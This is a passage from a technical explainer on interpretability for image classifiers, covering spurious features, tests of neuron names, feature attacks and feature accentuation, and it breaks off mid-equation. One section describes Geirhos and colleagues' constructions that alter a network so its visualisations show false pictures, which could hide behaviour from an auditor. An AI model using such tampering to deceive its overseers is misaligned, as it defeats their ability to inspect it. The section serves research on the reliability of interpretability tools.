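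RIVAL10 avoids this problem because people drew its object outlines. On RIVAL10, the networks were on average more sensitive to noise on the object than in the background, which suggests that the masks account for some of the similarity in Salient ImageNet. But other differences between the datasets could also contribute. Telling a dog from a truck takes less context than telling apart 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a spurious attribute in Salient ImageNet can be a separate object in the foreground rather than part of the background.

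Blurred masks are a less likely explanation for the drake's gap of more than 36 points, because they tend to make the two drops more alike. The water mask may still have covered part of the bird, and noise over a large area does more damage than noise over a small one. Singla and Feizi repeated the single-region tests with similar average amounts of noise in core and spurious regions and found similar trends.

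Even with a perfect mask, the noise test wouldn't show which features of the region the network uses. Noise at this level hides fine texture but leaves the main colours and outlines visible. A network that recognises water by its ripples would lose a lot of accuracy, while one that recognises it by its colour might lose none. A large drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network uses something in the region, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

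### Photographs with the attribute but not the object

The noise test removes information from a photograph that still contains the object. Spurious ImageNet, a test set by Neuhaus and colleagues, instead uses photographs that show a spurious attribute without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier that predicts "hummingbird" for such a photograph must have relied on something other than the bird. The test needs no masks, and its photographs contain no added noise or pasted parts.

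The dataset covers 100 spurious attributes, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per attribute. Neuhaus and colleagues found candidates by sorting the nine million OpenImages photographs by how much the relevant principal component contributed to the class score. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the attribute and not the object. Salient ImageNet lists no spurious neuron for 46 of the 100 classes, so its noise test could not have covered those classes.

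To score a classifier, they compare the probability $p_k$ that it gives to class $k$ on two sets of photographs: $x$ from the ImageNet validation images of that class, and $s$ from the images with only the attribute. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that a random photograph of the first kind gets the higher probability:

$$\text{AUC}_k=\Pr\big(p_k(x)>p_k(s)\big).$$

A score of 1 means every photograph with the object outranks every photograph without it, and 0.5 means the classifier ranks them no better than chance. The table shows averages over the 100 classes for some of the classifiers tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. The last column shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction that subtracts the contributions of spurious components.

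| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

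Training on ImageNet-21k first helped both networks that appear twice. One probable reason is that some of the spurious attributes, including bird feeders and flags, are classes of their own in that dataset, so a network has to learn to tell them apart from the objects they accompany. Some of the benefit disappears when training continues on ordinary ImageNet, where the ViT-B's score fell from 0.931 to 0.917.

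A classifier can have a high AUC and still mislabel many images, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a classifier gave every real hummingbird a probability of 0.95 and every lone feeder 0.80, its AUC would be 1, but it would still label every feeder a hummingbird. The ConvNeXt-L trained on the larger collection came close to this with "quill", whose spurious attribute is handwriting. Its AUC was 0.93, but it labelled more than 70% of the pages without a quill as "quill". Another class was "puck", where one classifier labelled all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that the puck is usually too small to see in the training photographs, and that the classifier had therefore learned the class from the players and the rink alone.

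#### Photographs that classifiers had already got wrong

Spurious ImageNet includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers (a robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) labeled incorrectly. The dataset therefore consists of difficult cases and can't show how often a bird feeder in an arbitrary photograph leads to the label "hummingbird".

The rule also makes the four classifiers look worse than others. If each of them independently mislabeled 10% of feeder photographs, about 5% of the photographs would be mislabeled by at least two of them. On those photographs, each of the four would be wrong about 52% of the time, but a fifth classifier with the same independent error rate would be wrong only 10% of the time. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, so the true distortion is smaller. Still, when a new type of network scores better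 than the robust ResNet-50, some of the difference may come from how the photographs were chosen.

Neuhaus and colleagues also collected ten photographs each of bird feeders without hummingbirds, buildings or canals without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. They did not use a classifier's labels or the components to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeder photographs as hummingbirds, eight of the building or canal photographs as gondolas, and seven of the flag photographs as flagpoles. At least for these three attributes, the error is common and not a product of image selection. Thirty photographs and one network are too few to show the same for the other 97 attributes.

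The search also cast doubt on the name of the hummingbird component. Many of the OpenImages photographs that ranked highly for it showed red flowers instead of feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders and that parts of these feeders imitate flowers. They added feeder photographs from another website. The component may respond to feeders and flowers separately or to some red, flower-like shape that both share. If the classifier labels a photograph of a feeder without a bird "hummingbird", the bird isn't necessary for the label, but we still don't know which property of the feeder is responsible.

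#### SpuFix as an experiment on the network

If a component really causes the wrong label, removing its contribution should prevent the error. SpuFix does this by changing the score of class $k$ to

$$z_k^{\text{fix}}(x)=z_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\big),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of components that people judged spurious for the class and $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of component $l$. If a feeder component adds 0.6 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix takes the 0.6 away. If the component lowers the score, SpuFix leaves it alone. The network needs no retraining.

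On the robust ResNet-50, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, with improvements in 95 of the 100 classes. For "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues think some of the correct answers that were lost had been right for the wrong reason, since the object is often outside the cropped picture.

Part of this improvement is guaranteed by the test's design, because the dataset contains photographs with a high contribution from the component, and subtracting that contribution is bound to lower their scores. On the thirty unfiltered photographs, which are a fairer test, SpuFix reduced the number of spurious labels from six to three for hummingbirds, from eight to four for gondolas and from seven to none for flagpoles. Unlike a heatmap or a noise test, this provides direct evidence that the components contributed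 to the errors. Half of the hummingbird and gondola errors remained, so other parts of the network also respond to feeders and buildings.

Other networks have no such components, so SpuFix looks for a counterpart. Let $\tilde c_k(x)$ be the list of neuron contributions to class $k$ in the other network and $\bar{\tilde c}_k$ its average over the class. The matching direction is

$$b_l\;\propto\sum_{x\in\text{class }k}\big(\tilde c_k(x)-\bar{\tilde c}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),$$

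which is the direction whose values vary most closely with the original component over the training photographs. The gains were much smaller here, as the table shows, although the average AUC rose for every ImageNet classifier tested. A direction matched in this way may pick up anything that tends to appear together with feeders. The small gains could mean that the other networks depend less on the attribute, or that the match is poor.

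### Testing the names of neurons

SpuFix works whether or not its components are named correctly. Testing a name requires comparing it with the neuron's responses to many images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, showed that most existing tests start from the same two lists. One contains the neuron's value for each image, and the other records whether the image shows the named attribute. The tests differ mainly in how they compare the lists, and the paper's framework covers 18 ways of doing so.

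For example, a neuron that responds to pets might be tested on six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It responds only to the dogs and the cat. IoU here counts images instead of pixels. It is the number of images that both excite the neuron and fit the name, divided by the number that do either. The name "pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 2/3 because it misses the cat, and "animal" scores 3/6 because it includes three images that don't excite the neuron.

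This example suggests two checks on any measure. One randomly removes half of the labels for a correct name, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of real neurons for which it did, averaged over several vision and language networks.

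| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly exciting images that fit the name | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of images fitting the name that excite the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC of the neuron's value for images with and without the attribute | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Difference in the neuron's average value with and without the attribute | 59.8% | 99.3% |
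| IoU over images | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks, including IoU and correlation. Correlation also did best in a comparison on neurons whose correct names were known, such as those that output class scores. The measures that failed mostly had trouble with rare attributes. If a neuron responds to one image in a thousand, wrongly leaving half of those images unmarked hardly changes its average response to the unmarked images.

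The good result for IoU doesn't apply to the floppy-ears test, because Moayeri and colleagues computed the overlap there only in photographs already known to contain the attribute. A name that was too narrow would therefore not have lowered the score.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes passing both checks as a minimum requirement. A measure that passes may still fail to separate attributes that usually appear together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show water, and a neuron responds to exactly those. If 95 of them also show sky, and sky appears in five others, the name "sky" gets an IoU of 95/105, or 0.90. Only ten photographs distinguish "water" from "sky". At the 13% error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured among crowd workers, a single worker would mislabel about 130 of the 1,000.

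#### Names tested on generated images

An image generator can supply rare combinations that a collection lacks. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses one to search for a name for what a neuron responds to. A language model proposes a name, the generator produces five images of it, and the neuron's average response to them is the name's score. The language model sees the scores so far and proposes another name, usually ten times in all. For one neuron, the starting list of ImageNet classes yielded "pool table" and "dumbbell". The search then reached "weightlifting", which drew a stronger response.

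For the neurons just before the class scores in a standard ResNet-50, the names had an average AUC of 0.97 for separating generated images of the named thing from other images, compared with 0.88 for the best earlier method. The neurons' values on real photographs correlated only weakly (0.081) with an image-text model's rating of how well each photograph fitted the name, though this was also the highest correlation among the methods compared.

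The AUC and the correlation can be so far apart because they measure different things. Generated images of dogs would activate the pet neuron much more than random images do, so "dog" would get an AUC near 1 although it leaves out cats. Tests on generated images generally can't penalise names that are too narrow, because nobody has marked the attribute in the other images. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their AUC fails one of the framework's checks and added the correlation for this reason. A low correlation doesn't prove that a name is wrong, though, because the image-text model makes mistakes and most photographs have nothing to do with any one neuron.

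The choice of generator also affects the result. When Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with a different generator from the one used in the test, the AUC fell but stayed above that of the earlier methods. The correlation, which is computed without generated images, was about the same with both generators.

#### Comparing each image with a lookalike

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses co-occurring attributes more directly. For each image that strongly excites a neuron, the method finds the most similar image that excites the neuron less than average. If the neuron responds to spider webs and nearly all its top images show a spider on a web, the similar images tend to show spiders or insects without webs.

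Their method represents each image as a vector of length 1 from CLIP. With $\phi^+$ for the exciting image and $\phi^-$ for its lookalike, it computes

$$v=\phi^+-\gamma\,\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-,$$

where $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the shared content to remove. In a simplified case with one axis for "web" and one for "spider", let the exciting image be $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the lookalike $(0,\,1)$. The spider dominates the original vector, so a method that uses only exciting images would choose "spider". With $\gamma=1$, the result is $(0.6,\,0)$ and only the web remains. The method did choose "spider web" for a real unit of this kind, where the older methods answered "spider" or "garden spider". One of the unit's top images showed a web without a spider, which supports the new name.

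The subtraction can also remove what the neuron responds to. For one neuron that responded to elephants, the lookalikes showed other animals in similar surroundings. Subtracting what they shared with the elephant images removed much of the information about the animal, and the method returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$ it returned "African elephant". There is no general rule yet for setting $\gamma$, so users still have to check the images to see which answer makes sense.

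On a ResNet-50, generated images of the chosen names raised the neurons to 34.4% of their maximum value on average, compared with 28.2% for the same approach without lookalikes and 31.0% for the older Linear Explanations method. But Linear Explanations correlated better with real photographs (0.276 against 0.242, averaged over four networks). It has an advantage on that measure because it learns from the neuron's whole range of values using similar ratings. The contrastive method may also benefit from the weakness of generated images, since it tends to produce narrow names. For one neuron it gave "thatch palm" where Linear Explanations gave "palm".

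Linear Explanations also scored highest among programs in the crowd-sourced test by Oikarinen and colleagues, with an average correlation of 0.195 across a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. MAIA, a system in which a language model can generate and edit images to test its own guesses, averaged 0.125, so being able to run experiments on a neuron did not by itself lead to better names.

#### Removing the named object

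Image editing can test whether a neuron has been named correctly, starting from a photograph that already excites it. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a generative model remove the named object and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the corresponding neurons' values almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a matching heatmap, because it shows that the surroundings alone barely excited the neuron. It doesn't show whether the neuron responded to the volcano's shape, smoke or colour, because all three disappeared together. The model also sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so when a neuron kept its value, the name might have been wrong or the photograph might have been badly edited.

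The same approach could test a name inferred from a feature attack. If the attack on the cougar photograph suggests that the neuron responds to wires, an editor could remove the wires from one copy and the cougar from another. The name would gain support if the neuron's value fell much further in the copy without wires. None of these benchmarks includes names obtained from feature attacks, so we can't compare their scores with those of the automatic methods.

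## Whether an amplified image explains the original activation

When a feature attack makes the wires in the cougar photograph grow, it is tempting to conclude that the wires had excited the neuron all along. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps:

1. The attack raised the neuron's value.
2. The wires grew.
3. So the neuron responds to wires.
4. So the wires caused the neuron's response in the original photograph.

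Anyone can check the first two claims against the numbers and the pictures, but the other two are inferences. The last claim is the weakest of the four, and it is the one an engineer needs to explain why a classifier failed on a particular photograph.

### What a higher value and thicker wires establish

A higher activation means less if the attack has driven the neuron far outside its normal range, as Neuhaus and colleagues warned. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised images for single channels inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. One channel normally reached values of 3 to 5, but the optimised image drove it to 14.3 and showed a jumble of eyes, paws and fur. An extreme value doesn't always produce a jumbled image. A sparse autoencoder unit that normally reached 3 to 4 was driven to 10.6, and its optimised images consistently showed diagonal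 strokes, matching its example images.

The attack can also alter all 150,528 pixel values, so the wires could grow visibly while most of the rise in activation comes from a faint change in the fur that nobody notices. A researcher can test this by keeping only the changes that fall on the wires and running the network again. If the full attack raises the neuron's activation from 2 to 10 and the wire pixels alone raise it to 9, the wires account for most of the rise. If the wire pixels raise it only to 3, the amplified image is misleading.

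Even if the wires account for the whole rise in activation, this shows only that adding wires to this photograph increases the neuron's activation. The neuron may also respond to fur, or to any thin dark line.

### When the attack amplifies the wrong attribute

The last step can fail for the toy neuron $f = 0.9a + 0.1b$, where $a$ is the amount of wire and $b$ is the amount of fur. An example is an attack of length 2 on a photograph with a lot of fur and almost no wire ($a = 0.1$, $b = 9$).

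| | Wire | Fur | Contribution of wire | Contribution of fur | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| After the attack | 2.09 | 9.22 | 1.88 | 0.92 | 2.80 |

The attacked image contains about twenty times as much wire as the original but only 2% more fur, even though fur supplied 0.90 of the original activation of 0.99. Comparing the two images would therefore wrongly suggest that the neuron had responded mainly to wires. The attack follows the gradient, which depends on how much the activation would rise with more of each attribute, while the original activation depends on how much of each attribute was already present.

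The attack can be even more misleading when a neuron's response levels off. Suppose that $f = \min(b, 1) + 0.1a$, where $b$ measures fur and $a$ measures wire, and that a photograph has $b = 1$ and $a = 0.1$. Fur supplies 1 of the total activation of 1.01, but more fur has no effect, so the attack can increase the activation only by adding wire. An attribute that the attack doesn't amplify may therefore still be the one that excited the neuron.

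If only wires excite the neuron, it is safe to conclude that wires caused the original activation. But an attack on one photograph can't establish that the neuron responds only to wires. The counterexample requires a neuron that responds to two attributes and a photograph dominated by the attribute with the smaller weight.

Starting from a neuron's top photographs gives some protection against identifying the wrong cause. If the amounts of wire and fur both run from 0 to 10, a photograph full of wire gives the toy neuron a value of at least 9, and one full of fur but without wire gives it only 1. The top photographs would therefore mostly show wires, and the attack would identify the right cause. The protection is weaker when researchers rank photographs within a single class, as Singla and Feizi did, because a class of long-haired dogs may contain hardly any wires. It disappears when someone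 has to explain a particular misclassified photograph, because they can't choose a better one.

### Adding a heatmap or removing the attribute

One reply is that people should use the attack together with a heatmap of the original photograph, which helps if the attributes are in different places. If the fur is in the middle and the only wire runs along the edge, the heatmap will be red in the middle while the attack thickens the wire at the edge. The viewer can see from this mismatch that the wire may not have caused the original response. If the wire crosses the fur, both attributes fall in the same heatmap cells, and the viewer can't detect the error from the heatmap.

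Removing each attribute in turn shows how much the neuron depends on it, even when the attributes overlap. Without the fur, the toy neuron's activation falls from 0.99 to 0.09, and without the wire it falls only to 0.90. The edit has to leave everything else unchanged, which is hard for attributes such as texture, and the attributes have to contribute separately. If $f = \max(a, b)$ and both amounts are 1, removing either one changes nothing. If $f = ab$, removing either one brings the activation to zero, so each seems to explain the whole response. Removing the attributes separately and then together distinguishes these cases.

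Another option is to run the attack in reverse to lower the neuron's value. Amounts of wire and fur can't be negative, and the photograph has only 0.1 of wire to lose, so almost all of a change of length 2 must come from removing fur. The fur falls from 9 to about 7, and the neuron's value falls from 0.99 to 0.70. The reversed attack therefore points to fur, whereas the ordinary attack pointed to wires. It may work less well on real networks, where a search can silence even a robust unit with an image fairly close to the original.

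Attribution can also come before amplification. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) describe a method called TEXTER in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. It starts from one photograph and its predicted class, and uses integrated gradients to find the six neurons or autoencoder units that contributed most to the class score. It then optimises an image to raise their sum, and picks the phrases that best match that image from a list written by language models. For a water snake that a network had labelled "stick insect", the phrases included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network had mistaken twigs for limbs.

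This order avoids amplifying a neuron that played no part in the prediction. But the photograph influences the optimisation only through the choice of neurons. If one of the six were the toy neuron, TEXTER could correctly select it because of fur in the photograph and then generate an image of wires. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the network gave the optimised image the same label as the photograph. For a ResNet-50, the labels matched 92% of the time. For a vision transformer, they matched 11% of the time with raw neurons and 99% with autoencoder units. A matching label shows that the new image contains enough evidence for the class, but that evidence may differ from the evidence in the photograph.

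### Networks altered to produce false pictures

So far the optimised picture has at least shown something that excites the neuron in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which even this was false. Their first construction replaces a unit that responds to feathers with a small circuit. Let $F$ be the value of the feather unit and $D$ the value of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier outputs $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for optimised images. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

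$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C.$$

Suppose $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 7$. For a photograph, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 7, so $A$ copies the feather unit. For an optimised image, $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 0, so $A$ copies the doughnut unit. A researcher who optimises an image for $A$ therefore sees a doughnut, even though $A$ responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception-V1, an older convolutional network also called GoogLeNet, so that visualizing any unit in its last layer produced another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*.

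A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit a term that is zero for photographs and dominates once the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. In a ResNet-50, all 512 units of one layer then produced nearly identical amplified images, and accuracy did not change.

Feature attacks start from photographs and usually use robust networks, and neither choice prevented the deception. The second construction still worked when the optimisation started from a photograph. It also worked on a robust ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. The classifier from the first construction also recognised the robust network's optimised images, with 99.2% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues did not report testing a robust network with a photograph as the seed image.

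The first construction may be less effective against a feature attack, because its classifier learned to recognise optimisations that started from noise. A feature attack starts from a photograph, so the circuit would at first behave like the feather unit. Geirhos and colleagues themselves point out that an optimisation that stops before the neuron leaves its normal range might never trigger the second construction's extra term. They expect that someone who knew of this defence could design around it.

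Such tampering matters if a company wants to hide something from an auditor. For networks that nobody has tampered with, the constructions show only that a unit's optimised pictures can fail to reflect how it responds to photographs.

### How ordinary networks process optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split in an unaltered Inception-V1. If an optimised picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers leading to the class score. For ten classes, they used rank correlation to compare the activations from optimised pictures and photographs in each layer. They scaled the result so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

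In the first two thirds of the network, the optimised pictures scored close to 0. In those layers, an optimised picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The odd appearance of the optimised pictures doesn't alone explain this result. When the network was shown photographs from a dataset chosen to contain no ImageNet classes, it processed those of the same class more alike than it processed optimised pictures and photographs, except in the last few layers.

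This weakens the inference from "the wires grew" to "the neuron responds to wires", because an image that activates the neuron by an unusual route may reveal little about what normally activates it. But the test used class scores, a standard network and pictures that started from noise, and did not cover feature attacks or robust networks. Even if a feature attack passed the test, a viewer could still name the wrong attribute. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimised picture of a cow on grass should activate the same units as the photographs do, but the viewer may conclude that the unit responds to cows.

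### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Their third argument is a theorem. Suppose someone knows the image that excites a unit most, the image that excites it least, and the unit's value for both. How well can this person predict its value for other images? Always guessing the midpoint between the two values can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem establishes that, for neural networks in general, no other rule has a better guarantee. For any unit $f$ and any prediction rule $D$, there is a unit $f'$ with the same two extreme images and values for which the largest error is at least

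$$\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The main idea of the proof can be shown in one dimension. Let $x$ run from 0 for the least exciting image to 1 for the most exciting one. One unit's activation stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises to 1. Another unit's activation rises from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. The two units have identical extremes, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is at 0 and the second is at 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A companion theorem proves that the extremes don't even guarantee that one can tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

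The result still holds if we know that the function only rises or that it consists of flat pieces joined together, but it can fail if we know that the function changes slowly enough. Adversarial training encourages slower change, but doesn't guarantee a useful limit on it for each neuron.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it is compatible with experiments in which people predict units' responses better than chance. A feature attack also gives more information than the two extremes, because a researcher can record the neuron's activation on the original photograph and at every step of the ascent. These measurements would distinguish the two units above if the path ran from 0 to 1. They would not show how the neuron responds to images off the path, such as the same photograph without fur.

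In another experiment, Geirhos and colleagues did start from photographs. They ran the ascent for 84 units of Inception-V1 and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The toy neuron, whose gradient never turns, is the extreme case. But a second measure, how far the ascent deviated from a straight line, was not significantly related to interpretability, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

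### Feature accentuation

The most direct answer to these criticisms is feature accentuation, which Hamblin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Feature Accentuation*. It starts from a photograph, like a feature attack, but it works on standard networks and tries to keep the network's processing close to what it was for the original. With $x_0$ for the photograph, $x(z)$ for the altered image, $s$ for the value of the chosen feature and $h_\ell$ for the activations in layer $\ell$, it maximises

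$$s\big(\tau(x(z))\big)-\lambda\,\big\|h_\ell\big(\tau(x(z))\big)-h_\ell\big(\tau(x_0)\big)\big\|.$$

The first term increases the feature's activation. The second penalises the distance between the altered image and the photograph, measured in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimisation adjusts $z$, a list of wave patterns from coarse to fine that together make up the image, because adjusting pixels directly tends to produce fine noise. The symbol $\tau$ stands for a random crop with some added noise. Each step averages over 16 such crops and applies each one to both the photograph and the altered image.

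#### Choosing the layer and the strength

Many earlier methods measured the distance in pixels. When Hamblin and colleagues did so, faint patterns spread over the whole picture. They explain this with the example of an image striped in two slightly different shades of grey. It differs from a uniform image of either shade in only half its pixels, so its pixel distance to either is about 0.71 times the distance between the two uniform images. But the stripes stand out to a person and in a network's early layers, which detect edges. A penalty on pixel distance is therefore small for faint stripes, while a penalty on distance in an early layer is large.

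Measuring the distance in a late layer gave distorted pictures, because images that look very different can have similar activations there. Early layers worked best, and most of the paper's experiments used one called mixed3a.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the whole picture changes, and if it is too large, nothing visible happens. The useful range differed between the networks Inception-V1 and VGG11, but within each network it was similar across 50 photographs. A user therefore has to find it only once per network and layer.

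The toy counterexample still holds with the penalty. Suppose a unit of wire and a unit of fur change layer $\ell$ by the same amount. The change of any given size that raises the feature most still contains nine times as much wire as fur. The penalty affects how much the image changes and rules out some unnatural changes, but the amplified image still shows what would raise the feature.

#### The iguana and the school bus

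Hamblin and colleagues found an example of this problem when they took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the class scores that the photograph had lowered most, including the score for "school bus". Parts of a school bus appeared on the iguana, although the network had detected no evidence of a school bus in the original photograph. A viewer who saw only the result could easily have thought that the network had detected such evidence.

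Their remedy is to hide the altered image wherever an attribution map is weak. An ordinary map would not do, since rescaling each map by its own range creates a red patch even where the response is faint. They instead collect the map values from many photographs and choose two percentiles. With $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the values at those percentiles, a map value $u$ gets the opacity

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u\le P_1,\\[1mm] \dfrac{u-P_1}{P_2-P_1} & \text{if } P_1<u<P_2,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } u\ge P_2.\end{cases}$$

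If $P_1$ is 2 and $P_2$ is 6, a cell with the value 3 shows the accentuation at 25% opacity, and a cell with the value 8 shows it at full opacity. If no cell exceeds 2, the accentuation is hidden everywhere, as it should be for the school bus.

Masking puts the heatmap reply into practice and has the same limit. The mask can show that a region produced no response. But where wire and fur share a region that did produce a response, the mask uncovers whatever the optimisation drew there, which may be wire even if the fur caused the response.

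#### The path test again

Hamblin and colleagues repeated the comparison of internal activations with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, accentuating each towards its own class. The accentuated images' activations correlated *more* strongly with those of other photographs in the class than the photographs' activations correlated with one another. They excluded each accentuated image's correlation with its own seed image, which would have been high anyway.

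A score above that of real photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because a highly stereotyped image of a cat could score higher than real photographs of cats. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and an unrelated individual part of equal variance. The activations of two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while those of an image with only the common part have a correlation of about 0.71 with those of each photograph.

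The result answers the objection that all optimised images take unnatural routes through the network. But it concerns how typical an image is of its class, and explaining one photograph requires staying close to how the network processed that photograph. Hamblin and colleagues found that these goals favour different values of $\lambda$. Larger values kept the image closer to its seed, but moderate values made it most similar to the class. The experiment also used class scores, so it doesn't establish that accentuations of individual hidden neurons follow natural routes.

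#### The user test

Their experiment with people comes closer to testing explanations of a particular response. They chose 50 units from a middle layer of Inception-V1. For each unit, they picked a patch of a photograph that excited it strongly but had a very different representation in that layer from the patch that excited it most. Such a patch may excite the unit for a different reason, so the unit's top photograph could explain that response poorly.

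Participants then had to choose which of two new patches would excite the unit more. Both were about equally similar to the patch in question, but one excited the unit and the other left its activation at zero. One group saw the accentuated patch as an explanation, another saw the unit's top patch, and a third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Standard error | Units for which it was best |
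|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top patch | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated patch | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports that accentuation gave better results on average, with $p = 0.021$ in a two-sample t-test, but doesn't name the two groups it compared. The printed errors don't support that p-value for either possible comparison, because the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 7 points, and accentuation was only 2.5 points ahead of the top patch and 8.1 ahead of no explanation.

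The errors look too large. They match what we would expect if each person in the three groups (98, 97 and 98 people) had answered only one question. If everyone answered all 50 questions, and the answers were independent, each error would be about 0.7 points. A p-value near 0.02 would then fit the comparison with the top patch, and the comparison with no explanation would give a far smaller one. This is a guess about the analysis, and the published numbers can't confirm it.

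Even on the favourable reading, the effect is small, and people who saw an accentuation were still wrong about four times in ten. No group saw both kinds of explanation, and none saw a heatmap, although Hamblin and colleagues recommend using accentuation together with attribution maps. They also warn that finding a spurious attribute may require moving far from the original photograph, which the penalty discourages.

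### Optimisation guided by image generators

Searching only among images a generator can produce also avoids meaningless noise on a standard network. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a realistic image remains. A text prompt usually guides the process.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a version of Stable Diffusion with no randomness after the starting noise, so the image is a fixed function of that noise and the numbers that encode the prompt. The method computes how a neuron's value depends on those inputs, through every denoising step, and adjusts them to raise or lower the value. This can show what grows in the image and what disappears as the value changes. For one neuron that crowd workers had labelled spurious for "fiddler crab", comparing images with high and low values linked the neuron to sand.

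*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the neuron's response to the image guides the choice of words. The user gets a readable prompt along with the images. The paper applies this method to the five most active neurons for the class "dog sled" in a robust ResNet-50 and finds that none represents a sled. In a test on 30 classes, an average of 75 out of 100 images generated from the optimised prompts received the intended label, compared with 65 for prompts that contained only the class name. Most of the gain came from classes with spurious attributes, where the average rose from 43 to 63.

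#### Sampling natural images that excite a feature

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin with a definition of what such a picture should be. They want a collection of images that excite a feature strongly on average but otherwise differ as little as possible from natural images. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's value. The closest distribution that reaches a required average value has the form

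$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the feature counts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Suppose 90% of natural images leave a feature at 0, 9% give it the value 1 and 1% give it the value 3. With $\beta = 1$, the three shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With $\beta = 2$, they become 16%, 12% and 72%. Raising $\beta$ gradually shifts the collection towards strong responses, whereas ordinary feature visualisation looks only for the image that activates the feature most strongly.

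Nobody can list all natural images, so Zhou and colleagues sample from this distribution with a diffusion model. Their algorithm, EnergyDPS, starts from pure noise and repeats four operations:

1. From the current noisy image $x_i$, predict the clean image $\hat x_0$ that it would become.
2. Compute the feature's value $s(\hat x_0)$ and its gradient with respect to $x_i$.
3. Carry out the diffusion model's usual denoising step, which gives $x'_{i-1}$.
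4. Move the result slightly in the direction that raises the feature:

$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0),$$

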